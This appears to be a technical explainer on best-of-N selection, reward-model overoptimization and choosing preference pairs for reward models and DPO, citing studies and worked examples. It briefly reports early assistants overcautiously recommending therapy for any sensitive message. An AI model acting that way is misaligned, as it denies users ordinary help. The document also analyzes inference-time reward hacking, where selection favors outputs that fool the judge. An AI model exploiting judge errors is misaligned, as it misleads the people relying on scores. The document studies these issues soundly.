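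Agreement rates alone cannot show whether people have different preferences or make random mistakes. If 83% of people firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B, two people picked at random agree about 72% of the time. They agree just as often if everyone prefers A but picks B by mistake 17% of the time. Asking the same people again distinguishes the two cases, because they would always repeat their verdicts in the first but would do so only about 72% of the time in the second.

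In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their own verdicts only 68.0% of the time. Inconsistency within each person could therefore explain much of the disagreement between people, though the rates of self-agreement and agreement between people come from different tasks. Collecting more votes reduces the error from inconsistency, but when people disagree because their values differ, it only gives a more precise estimate of how they are split.

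People may still make a better panel than models. On the sentence task, Kohli estimates that ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. But the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people, so the calculation counts a reasonable minority reading as an error.

### What a pooled winner means

If 60% of judges want a short answer and 40% want a detailed one, the short answer wins the pooled vote. The Bradley-Terry model gives it a lead of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points, the same lead it would get if every judge slightly preferred it. But the detailed answer may be much better for 40% of users, and a pool with more experts might have reversed the result. The answer this group of judges favors may therefore not be the best one for the person who asked.

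Sometimes there is not even a majority favorite. Suppose a third of judges rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The pooled preferences form a cycle even though every judge is consistent, so more careful judges would not remove it.

The judge can take the user's wishes into account when they are known. Guan and Du added a sixth judge that preferred concise solutions, and they gave its vote triple weight. The chosen AIME solutions became 13% shorter for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 16% shorter for GPT-5.2, with the loss of at most three correct answers.

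## Does producing more candidates make the selected output better?

More candidates usually help at first, because a larger set is more likely to contain a good answer. But a larger set is also more likely to contain a bad answer that the judge overrates. When an imperfect reward model selects the output, quality often peaks and then declines as the set grows. Tests of pairwise judges mostly show improvement, but the tests used at most 64 candidates.

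### Is there a good answer to find?

If each candidate is good with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $N$ is good is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

With $p$ at 5%, this is 56% for 16 candidates and 96% for 64.

The formula applies to one prompt at a time, and $p$ varies between prompts. If a model has a 20% chance of being right on every prompt, 16 candidates will include a correct answer for 97% of prompts. If it is instead always right on a fifth of prompts and never right on the rest, that share stays at 20% however many candidates it generates.

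Real models fall somewhere in between. For *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du checked why their knockout failed with 16 candidates:

| Test and model | Correct answer chosen | No correct candidate | Correct candidate passed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT, GPT-5.2 | 41.9% | 57.0% | 1.1% |
| HMMT, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.1% | 34.4% | 6.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 72.0% | 12.7% |
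| Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.0% | 34.3% | 13.7% |
| Legal chess moves, GPT-5.2 | 72.3% | 19.0% | 8.7% |

A perfect judge would have added only 1.1 points to GPT-5.2's HMMT score, so any large improvement had to come from more or different candidates. On Humanity's Last Exam, better judging could have added about 13 points for either model, though the questions were multiple choice, so some correct candidates may have been lucky guesses.

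Best-of-N can select a correct answer that is rare among the candidates, whereas majority voting selects it only if it is the most common. Let $\Delta$ be the model's probability of giving the correct answer minus its probability of giving the next most likely one. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that majority voting needs on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ samples and best-of-N only $1/\Delta$. For a gap of five percentage points, that is 400 samples versus 20, up to constant factors. Best-of-N has this advantage only if the judge recognizes the correct answer.

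### Why the winner is usually overrated

Suppose the quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge's score is the quality plus an independent error that follows the same curve. A perfect judge would always pick the best of 16 answers, which has an average quality of 1.77.

Each score is the sum of an answer's quality and an independent error, both with a standard deviation of 1, so the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The highest of 16 scores therefore averages $\sqrt{2}\times 1.77 = 2.50$. Quality and error vary equally, so each contributes half of that on average. The selected answer therefore has an expected quality of 1.25, and its score overstates its quality by an average of 1.25.

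| Candidates | Quality of the true best | Quality of the best-scored |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 |

This judge needs about 100 candidates to match what a perfect judge gets from 16. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value.

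Still, the last column keeps rising, because when quality and error are independent and both follow bell curves, a higher score always means higher expected quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that this kind of error cannot explain why quality eventually falls.

### When errors have heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. This matters when explaining a high score. An answer could score 6 because its quality and error are both 3, or because its quality is an average 0 and its error is 6.

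A score of 6 could come from average quality (0) and an error of 6, or from a quality of 3 and an error of 3. A quality of 3 is about 90 times rarer than a quality of 0. If errors follow a bell curve, an error of 6 is about 730,000 times rarer than an error of 3, so the score almost certainly reflects some real quality. If doubling the size of an error instead makes it only eight times rarer, the explanation with average quality is about 11 times as likely as the other. Very high scores then mostly come from very large errors, and generating more candidates mostly finds larger errors.

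*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that selecting answers that score above a threshold can stop helping as the threshold rises. If the error in the score is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the expected quality of those answers falls back to the overall average, so in the limit selecting by score is no better than picking at random.

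More candidates become harmful when the overrated answers are also worse than average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that with power-law errors, a measure can even become negatively correlated with the goal. A simpler example needs no extreme scores. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are correct, and the judge ranks these above ordinary wrong answers. But one answer in 200 is a polished wrong answer that the judge ranks above everything. The selected output is correct if the set contains a correct answer and no polished wrong one, which has probability

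$$0.995^N - 0.795^N.$$

| Candidates | Correct answer present | Correct answer selected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 59% | 58% |
| 16 | 97% | 90% |
| 64 | nearly 100% | 73% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 28% |

Accuracy peaks at 17 candidates, so a judge that is wrong about only 0.5% of answers works very well for small sets but very badly for large ones.

It isn't clear that real reward models have heavy-tailed errors. When Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 outputs from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with the reward model Starling, the scores roughly followed a bell curve. However, their result for answers above a threshold assumes that errors are independent of quality, and they think real errors probably aren't. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports that for one class of heavy-tailed rewards, which excludes power laws,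 the winner's expected score grows no faster than a power of $\log N$. Best-of-N therefore avoids the most severe failures that reinforcement learning can produce with such rewards.

### Measured curves for reward models

Asking people to rate thousands of outputs is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place. Its preferences trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, which then did the selecting. As N grew, the large model's score for the selected output rose and then fell. The gain over a single output followed

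$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log N - \tfrac{N-1}{N}},$$

where $d$ measures how far selection moves the outputs from what the model usually writes, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The researchers chose this formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000.

The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at twice that value. Since $d$ grows very slowly with N, the gain also declines slowly as N increases. If it peaks at about 150 candidates, the formula implies that it returns to zero only at about 26 million.

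Other declines are much steeper. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answer questions and used an open reward model to select among up to 512 candidates for each. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. On the harder and more varied questions of BigBench-Hard, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. In one GSM8K problem, the answer the reward model scored highest among 1,000 was a long step-by-step solution that mixed up two people's laundry and reached the wrong result.

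Training the reward model on more data raises the peak gain, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter model, then selected from up to 8,192 candidates. The highest gain grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of training comparisons. In their theory, the number of candidates worth generating also grows with $M$, so no single number is best for all reward models. Both this study and the one by Gao and colleagues measured quality with a larger reward model, so neither directly shows how many candidates it would take before people saw quality decline.

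### Stopping early and penalizing uncertain winners

A reward model can be accurate on typical answers and badly wrong on the rare ones that best-of-N selects. Suppose the goal is to match the best 1% of a model's outputs. If all of the reward model's squared error falls on that 1%, the squared error there is 100 times the average, so the typical error is 10 times as large. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) use this to prove a limit on how well any selection method that relies on such a reward model can do. They also prove that best-of-N gets worse once N is too large.

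The simplest remedy is to stop near the N at which expected quality stops rising, which Khalaf and colleagues find using a sample of answers with known quality. The curve can turn more than once, although they state that it has at most one peak or trough, whatever the relation between score and quality. Suppose the top 1% of answers by score are correct, the next 25% wrong, the next 37% correct and the rest wrong. Accuracy is then 38% with one candidate, 43% with two, 14% with ten and 99% with 500. The curve has a single peak if quality rises with the score up to some point and falls after it, but checking a wide range of N is safer than stopping at the first decline.

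Another option is soft best-of-N, which draws the output at random with probabilities proportional to $e^{\lambda \times \text{score}}$. A small $\lambda$ makes the draw nearly uniform, and a very large $\lambda$ gives ordinary best-of-N. In a simulation by Khalaf and colleagues where the scores were misleading only among the top 5% of answers, a well-chosen $\lambda$ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N with around 50 candidates. Results for robot-control models were weaker. With 75 candidates, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found no setting that was best for both safe task completion and avoiding violations under every type of error.

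Yu and colleagues instead lower the scores of unusual answers. They train a small network on the model's ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal features. The network's prediction error is larger for answers unlike those it has seen, and the method subtracts a multiple of that error from the score. On GSM8K, accuracy at N = 512 rose from 71.5% to 81.1%. On BigBench-Hard it rose from 1.7% to 11.0%, but using the penalty alone gave 22.1%, so the reward model was evidently lowering accuracy there. Some of the gain may come from formatting, since the penalty favored answers in the required format.

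Huang and colleagues use random rejection to keep the selected outputs closer to what the model usually writes. They prove that their method does not get worse as N grows. According to Yu and colleagues, the method is too conservative in practice and rarely beats best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

### Do pairwise judges show the same decline?

So far, pairwise selection has mostly improved with more candidates. Chen and colleagues' knockouts on GPQA improved up to 64 candidates. Guan and Du tested every number of candidates from 1 to 16, and their knockout generally improved too. Going from 8 candidates to 16 raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by 2.7 points on AIME, 2.2 on HMMT and 0.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. These candidate sets are small compared with the hundreds or thousands in the reward-model studies, so the results do not rule out a decline when pairwise judges choose from larger sets.

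One advantage of a round-robin is that each new candidate is another opponent for all the others, so random errors in the win rates shrink as N grows, while the error in a separate score stays the same. Aouad and colleagues prove that if quality follows a bell curve and the verdicts are independent and follow the Bradley-Terry model, the expected gap between the candidate with the most wins and the true best tends to zero as N grows.

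Comparing each candidate with more opponents doesn't correct a judge's consistent bias, though. If a judge prefers the polished wrong answer in every comparison, that answer wins any knockout or round-robin that includes it, and accuracy falls exactly as in the table above.

### Making candidates different

The usual way to vary candidates is to change the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. If two possible next words have probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, these become 94% and 6% at 0.5, and 67% and 33% at 2. A higher temperature produces more varied answers, but it can also make each one less likely to be good. Varying the instructions can also lead the model to try other approaches, and different models may be able to solve different problems.

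Chen and colleagues give an example with two models and two problems. Each model solves a different problem 20% of the time and never solves the other. Sixteen candidates from one model have a 97% chance of including a correct answer to one problem and no chance for the other, an average of 49%. Taking eight candidates from each model raises the average to 83%. In their experiments, the two models in the mixture also shared the judging, so more varied candidates may explain only part of the mixture's advantage.

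Near-duplicates reduce this benefit. If 16 candidates consist of eight answers, each written twice, they are no more likely to include a good one than eight candidates would be. Duplicates can also change the winner. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 90% of the time. In a round-robin, A has the highest win rate, at 65% against 60% for B. Adding one copy of C puts B ahead, with 70% against 63% for A.

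In a knockout, copies of an answer give it extra chances to win, even if it is overrated. An answer that wins 80% of its matches wins an eight-candidate knockout 51% of the time. With two copies among the eight, it wins 74% of the time on average, provided that the copies' results are independent. This rises to 78% if the copies start in opposite halves of the bracket and falls to 64% if they meet in the first round.

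Merging duplicates before the comparisons avoids these distortions and saves calls. For mathematics problems, it makes sense to record how often each final answer appeared, because a common answer is often more likely to be right.

### Splitting a budget between generating and judging

A knockout needs twice as many candidates if each one is half as likely to be correct. If the judge's advantage over guessing is halved, each match needs four times as many votes, assuming the votes are independent.

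The bell-curve example shows how much the best split depends on that condition. Suppose there are 64 calls, each answer and each score takes one call, and each candidate's scores are averaged. The table gives the expected quality of the selected answer.

| Candidates | Scores per candidate | All errors independent | Half of the error variance repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| 21 | 2 | 1.54 | 1.43 |
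| 16 | 3 | 1.53 | 1.37 |
| 8 | 7 | 1.33 | 1.14 |

If the judge's errors are independent, scoring each candidate two or three times works best. If half of the error variance repeats each time the judge scores the same candidate, it is better to score each candidate once and use the rest of the budget for new candidates. But more candidates help only until N is large enough that the selected answers are mostly overrated ones. A small set of prompts with known answers can show whether failures come more often from generation or from judging. If most failures have no correct candidate, the budget should go to generating more or different candidates. If the judge often passes over a correct candidate, the budget should go to better judging.

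## Which outputs should be paired to train a reward model?

A reward model learns only from the pairs in its training data, so the choice of pairs affects which outputs it can tell apart. Comparing outputs that are far apart in quality helps when there are few pairs, but covering the whole range of outputs the reward model will score matters more when there are many. That range shifts as the language model improves, so old pairs gradually become less useful.

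### Rankings of four to nine outputs

OpenAI had its InstructGPT labelers rank four to nine outputs per prompt to collect comparisons faster. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, most of the outputs came from models trained on answers written by labelers, and some came from models already trained with reinforcement learning.

A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairs, but these are not 36 independent pieces of evidence. If the labeler puts A above B and B above C, the ranking implies that A is above C, so the eight pairs of neighbors determine the other 28. There are 9! = 362,880 ways to rank nine outputs, so a ranking carries at most 18.5 bits of information, while 36 independent verdicts could carry 36 bits. Errors are also correlated, since a labeler who mistakenly puts the best output last gets eight pairs wrong.

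The overlap between pairs also explains why the reward model overfitted when OpenAI shuffled them into one dataset. Each text appears in eight pairs, so it affected up to eight separate training updates in a single pass. Keeping a prompt's pairs together replaces these with one update based on their average loss. For a prompt with $K$ outputs, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{K(K-1)/2}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\log\sigma(r_w-r_l),$$

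where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the preferred output and the other one. This also saves computation, because the reward model reads each of the nine outputs once instead of once per pair. And it stops long rankings from dominating. As Nathan Lambert points out in his book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), prompts with more outputs would otherwise contribute more to the total loss. A ranking of nine would count six times as much as a ranking of four, which has only six pairs.

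### Collecting new pairs as the model improves

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected its pairs in conversations. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two responses at each turn and chose the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from that response. The two responses could come from the same model or from different ones. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

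The helpfulness data came in three stages. The last column shows how often the final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on held-out pairs from each stage.

| Stage | Source of the responses | Comparisons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A 52-billion-parameter model not yet trained on comparisons | 44,000 | 74% |
| Rejection sampling | Usually the best of 16 samples from that model, as scored by an early reward model | 52,000 | 70% |
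| Online | Models trained by reinforcement learning and replaced about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 | 67% |

Accuracy fell because the responses became better and harder to tell apart. The later stages were needed because the early reward models were unreliable at high scores, where they had few training examples. Reinforcement learning pushes a language model toward those scores. It also makes the outputs less varied, so Anthropic kept several versions of the model in use at once.

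To test whether the newer pairs were better or just more numerous, Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on the 44,000 base comparisons and another on an equally large mixture, with about 15,000 from each stage. They then used each reward model to train a language model with the same settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the one trained with the mixture. This is good evidence for refreshing the pairs, although Bai and colleagues think the crowdworkers probably improved during the project, so the later labels may have been better as well.

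Their harmlessness data also lacked examples of very good responses. Crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the *more* harmful of the two. This made each conversation worse as it went on, so after the first turn the data contained no examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. Some early assistants gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this partly to the missing examples, and recommend that crowdworkers choose the better response instead.

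### What best-of-N pairs teach

Developers often sample N outputs, label the best one "chosen" and pair it with a "rejected" output from the same set. The rejected output may be picked at random from the other N−1 (best-vs-random) or be the lowest-ranked (best-vs-worst). With N = 2, both methods are the same as an ordinary comparison.

A larger N gives a better chosen output. But *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that a larger N also changes which scores the reward model learns and which outputs are compared in its training data.

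The effect on the scores is easiest to derive if the rejected output is a fresh sample from the same language model instead of one of the N candidates. Assume the judge never errs and no two outputs are equally good. Let $F$ be an output's quantile, the share of the model's outputs that are worse. The best of N has a quantile below $u$ only if all N candidates do, which has probability $u^N$. Differentiating gives the probability density of the chosen output's quantile, $N u^{N-1}$. The rejected output's quantile is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, so its density is 1.

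The chosen and rejected outputs are independent here. In that case, as the earlier paper by Pukdee and colleagues proved, Bradley-Terry scores fit exactly, and an output's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities:

$$r = \log\frac{N F^{N-1}}{1} = \log N + (N-1)\log F.$$

The margin between outputs with quantiles $F$ and $F'$ is therefore

$$(N-1)\log\frac{F}{F'}.$$

For outputs at quantiles 0.9 and 0.5, the margin is 0.59 with N = 2 and 4.1 with N = 8. With unlimited data, the reward model would give the better output a 64% chance of being preferred with N = 2 and a 98% chance with N = 8, even though the outputs and the judge are the same. The difference comes from the sampling, because a fresh sample beats the best of N in one pair out of N+1, which is a third of pairs with N = 2 and a ninth with N = 8. The learned scores always rank the outputs correctly because they rise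 with $F$, but the size of a margin depends on N and on the quantiles, so it doesn't measure how much better one output is.

If the rejected output is instead the worst of a separate set of N, its density is $N(1-F)^{N-1}$ and the margin changes to

$$(N-1)\left[\log\frac{F}{1-F}-\log\frac{F'}{1-F'}\right].$$

The table compares the two recipes.

| Quantiles of the two outputs | Random rejected output, N = 2 | Random rejected output, N = 8 | Worst-of-N rejected output, N = 2 | Worst-of-N rejected output, N = 8 |
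|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 1.6 | 11.3 | 2.2 | 15.4 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.59 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 15.4 |
| 0.99 and 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 2.4 | 16.8 |

When rejected outputs are chosen at random, the reward model's scores end up far apart for poor outputs and close together for good ones. This is a drawback if the model will later be used for best-of-N, where it mostly chooses among good outputs. When each rejected output is the worst of N, the scores of good outputs are as far apart as those of poor ones.

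In real collections, both outputs come from the same N candidates, so the chosen one is always better. Widening the margin between their scores therefore always lowers the loss, and no finite scores fit the data best. The learned scores then depend on what limits them, such as regularization. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, when the scores are limited, the learned margins approach those of the independent case as N grows. The average squared difference falls at least as fast as 1/(N−1) for best-vs-random and exponentially for best-vs-worst. The formulas above are therefore a better guide for large N than for small N.

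They also rely on a judge that never errs. When a real judge picks the best of many candidates, it often picks one that it overrates, and best-of-N pairs would teach the reward model the same mistake.

### Wider margins, fewer kinds of comparison

The order of two outputs is easier to learn when the margin between their scores is wide. A reward model trained on limited data estimates every margin with some error, but it ranks a pair wrongly only if the error exceeds the margin. An error of one point can reverse a margin of 0.59 but not one of 4.1.

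The price is that some kinds of comparison almost disappear. This table divides the language model's outputs into a better half and a worse half:

| Recipe | Both from the better half | Both from the worse half | One from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 2 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| N = 8, best-vs-random | 43% | 0.4% | 57% |
| N = 8, best-vs-worst | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99.2% |

If each training pair consists of the best and worst of N outputs, about 512 of 2,048 pairs compare two outputs from the worse half when N is 2, but only about eight do when N is 8. An N of 8 also leaves almost no comparisons between two good outputs. With unlimited data, the reward model would learn wide margins between the top outputs, but few of the pairs test those margins directly.

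Connectivity measures this loss. Take two possible reward models, $f$ and $g$, and let $\Delta f$ and $\Delta g$ be the margins they give to the same pair. Connectivity is the smallest possible value, over all choices of $f$ and $g$, of

$$\frac{E_{\text{training pairs}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}{E_{\text{test pairs}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}.$$

If it is close to zero, two reward models can rank nearly all the training pairs the same way and still rank the test pairs differently, so the training data cannot determine which one is right.

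As N grows, the comparisons in best-vs-random form a star in which every other output is linked to the best one. In best-vs-worst, they shrink toward a single link between the best and worst outputs, which leaves the outputs in between unconnected. Connectivity can therefore fall almost to zero with best-vs-worst. It falls less with best-vs-random because the rejected outputs still cover the whole range. If the rejected outputs are independent samples and the test pairs are random samples from the same language model, connectivity stays at about one half or higher.

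But connectivity depends on how often outputs are compared, not on how informative the results are. If the best output beats both X and Y every time, the results link X and Y through it but don't show which of the two is worse.

Pukdee and colleagues combine margin and connectivity in a lower bound on the reward model's accuracy. For test pairs whose quantiles are clearly different, the error term is proportional to

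$$\frac{C(n)}{N^2\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is connectivity and $C(n)$ shrinks as the number of training pairs, $n$, grows. A larger N helps through $N^2$ and hurts through $\lambda$. Once $n$ is large, the error is already small and a larger N has little left to improve. They conclude that the best N should fall as the dataset grows.

### The crossover appeared only on synthetic data

They first tested this on an artificial problem with 16 possible outputs for each of 16 prompts and a known true score for every output. The rejected outputs were independent samples. With few training pairs, a larger N gave higher accuracy. From 8,192 pairs upward, N = 2 was at least as accurate, and with 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points.

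Much of that gap arises because the worst outputs are rarely chosen when N is large. With 131,072 pairs, each prompt has about 8,192. At N = 8, the chosen output is one of the five worst with probability $(5/16)^8$, or about one in 11,000, so in a typical prompt those five are never chosen and the data contain almost no evidence of their order. At N = 2, one of them is chosen in about 800 pairs per prompt.

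The second test used real text. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered prompts from UltraFeedback, a broad public dataset of preferences about helpfulness, honesty and following instructions. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 acted as the judge and also labeled the test pairs. The researchers then trained a reward model with one new layer on top of an unchanged Llama model.

A larger N again helped when there were few pairs. With many pairs, a small N did as well but never better, so the predicted crossover did not appear. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that connectivity matters less here because the test pairs don't cover all outputs evenly. It may also be that the real reward model scores outputs by shared features of the text, so what it learns from comparing good outputs may carry over to poor ones. This carry-over would help less in a problem with 16 arbitrary items.

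Reward models trained on best-vs-worst pairs were more accurate than those trained on best-vs-random pairs when there were few pairs, and about as accurate when there were many. The broad pattern held when Gemma, Qwen and Ministral models replaced Llama, though results from small datasets varied more.

### Does picking the best of 16 count as one label?

The paper recommends a large N when labels are scarce, and a small N with more pairs when labels are cheap. In the UltraFeedback test, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. Using N = 2 required half as many generated outputs (16,384 instead of 32,768) but four times as many labels.

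That count treats "this is the best of 16" as a single label. Pukdee and colleagues justify this by noting that a tournament can find the best candidate in log₂ N comparisons, but this is the number of rounds. A knockout among 16 candidates takes 15 comparisons. If a person has to compare the outputs two at a time, the totals look quite different:

| | N = 16, 2,048 pairs | N = 2, 8,192 pairs |
|---|---|---|
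| Generated outputs | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Comparisons by the judge | 30,720 | 8,192 |
| Comparisons used in training | 2,048 | 8,192 |

By this count, N = 2 takes less work in both respects. The advice to use a large N makes sense when a person can pick the best candidate at a glance, as with images, the paper's own example. For long texts, the knockout would also produce 15 labeled pairs per prompt, and training on only one of them seems wasteful.

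### What range of quality should the candidates cover?

The margin between two outputs grows with the share of candidates whose quality falls between theirs, which Pukdee and colleagues call the "between mass". Changing the mix of candidates can therefore widen particular margins, whereas changing N widens or narrows all of them.

Suppose N is 4, rejected outputs are random, and a harmful output is at quantile 0.05. If 5% of candidates fall between it and an acceptable output, the acceptable output is at about 0.10 and the margin is 3 log 2, or 2.1. If more mediocre candidates raise that share to 35%, the acceptable output is at 0.40 and the margin is 3 log 8, or 6.2.

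The best candidates therefore depend on the task. A reward model for safety mostly has to separate harmful answers from acceptable ones, so the candidates should include many that are flawed but not dangerous. For reasoning, it mostly has to separate correct solutions from plausible wrong ones, so the candidates should come from a model good enough to produce near misses but not so good that it is nearly always right. For general chat, candidates should be spread over the middle and upper range of quality.

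To test the advice, the researchers altered the mix of candidates before forming best-vs-random pairs with N = 4. They kept a fifth of the samples regardless of score. They kept the rest only if their scores fell inside a chosen 30-percentile band, to make such outputs more common, or only if they fell outside it, to make them rarer. They trained reward models on 512 pairs and repeated each setting ten times.

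| Task | What raised accuracy | What lowered accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (PKU-SafeRLHF) | More low-scoring outputs | More high-scoring outputs; fewer low-scoring ones |
| Reasoning (GSM8K) | Fewer middle-scoring outputs | More high-scoring outputs |
| General (UltraFeedback) | Fewer middle- to high-scoring outputs | More of them in a single band |

The safety result fits the advice best. The reasoning result is harder to interpret, because a reader of the advice alone might have expected more middle-scoring outputs to help. Pukdee and colleagues explain that the Llama model was already strong at these problems. Its typical output scored about as high as the correct solutions in the test pairs, so a middle-scoring output was not a near miss. This explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the scores. The useful range depends on the model's ability, and the only way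 to find it is to check how the model's outputs score relative to the pairs that matter.

The reasoning test was also somewhat artificial. The judge often gave correct solutions lower scores than incorrect ones, so the researchers kept only test pairs in which the correct solution scored at least two points higher.

### How bad should the rejected output be?

Two other groups studied the choice of pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the same loss as a reward model, but an output's score is

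$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives to output $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the reference model (usually the model before this training), and $\beta$ is a constant. Training raises the probability of chosen outputs relative to rejected ones. The quality of the resulting language model is therefore only indirect evidence of which pairs would produce a good reward model.

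A common recipe is to generate five answers per prompt, score them with an existing reward model, and pair the highest with the lowest. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried this with up to 200 answers per prompt. They trained two versions each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B using UltraFeedback prompts, then measured their length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Win rates did not improve steadily with more answers, and the instruction-tuned version of Llama got worse.

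They then looked for better pairs among the 200 answers. For each prompt, they picked seven answers: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the average score and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. Seven answers make 21 pairs, so they trained 21 versions of each of the four models, or 84 in all.

Training worked best when the rejected answer scored about two standard deviations below the average and the preferred answer was either the highest-scoring one or about two standard deviations above the average. Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 48.2% of its comparisons when the two answers were two standard deviations above and below the average, about three points more than with the usual way of choosing pairs. When the rejected answer was one standard deviation above the average, the win rate was only 34.6%. Models improved little when the two answers had similar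 scores, but no choice of pair left a model worse than it was before training.

The lowest of 200 scores is typically about 2.7 standard deviations below the average, so the preferred choice of rejected answer is bad but not the worst available. Pairing the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers also produced the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting. The worst answer may differ from the best in some obvious way that the model learns quickly but that doesn't help it improve good answers. The shrinking connectivity of best-vs-worst pairs is another reason to expect them to harm training. But Pukdee and colleagues saw no such harm in their reward models, which they tested only up to N = 16.

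For practical use, Xiao and colleagues recommend taking the lowest-scoring of five random answers as the rejected one and the highest-scoring of all the answers as the chosen one. With this recipe, performance improved as more answers were sampled, up to a point. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for the point two standard deviations below the mean, but if scores follow a bell curve, it averages only 1.2 standard deviations below, and reaching 2 would take about 27 answers. Since the recipe works anyway, avoiding extremely low scores probably matters more than matching that exact point.

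### Pairing the current model with an older one

When training a model over repeated rounds, developers can pair two outputs from the current model, or one from the current model and one from the reference model it started from. Comparing the two models shows whether training has helped, but the current model's output may be better in ways the model has already learned.

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, propose a way of mixing the two. Half the pairs are ordinary samples from the current model. In the other half, one output comes from a model that exaggerates the changes made by training, and the other from a model that partly undoes them. If $p$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the current and reference models give to a possible next word, the two altered models use probabilities proportional to

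$$p\left(\frac{p}{p_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\beta}\quad\text{and}\quad p\left(\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{p}\right)^{\beta}.$$

Suppose there are two possible next words, and training has raised the first one's probability from 50% to 80%. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the first altered model gives it 82% and the second 78%. These small shifts add up over an answer of several hundred words.

The argument for doing this is that fitting comparisons and improving outputs are different goals. When an output's reward margin over another grows from 3 to 4, its chance of winning barely changes, so the training loss gives the improvement little weight even if it is large. Feng and colleagues prove that, with an idealized version of their sampling, each training step moves the model in nearly the same direction as maximizing the true reward minus a penalty for straying from the reference model.

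They tested the method by training Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using a Skywork reward model in place of a human judge. They collected new comparisons for all the prompts before each round of training in the iterative setting, and at every training step in the online setting. The table shows the average score from the same Skywork model, where higher is better, and the drift from the reference model, where lower is better.

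| Source of each pair | Iterative: score | Iterative: drift | Online: score | Online: drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two samples from the current model | −10.16 | 35.20 | −4.96 | 21.50 |
| Best and worst of eight from the current model | −10.13 | 32.38 | −5.54 | 12.35 |
| One current, one reference | −10.51 | 22.86 | −6.42 | 16.46 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −4.88 | 15.42 |

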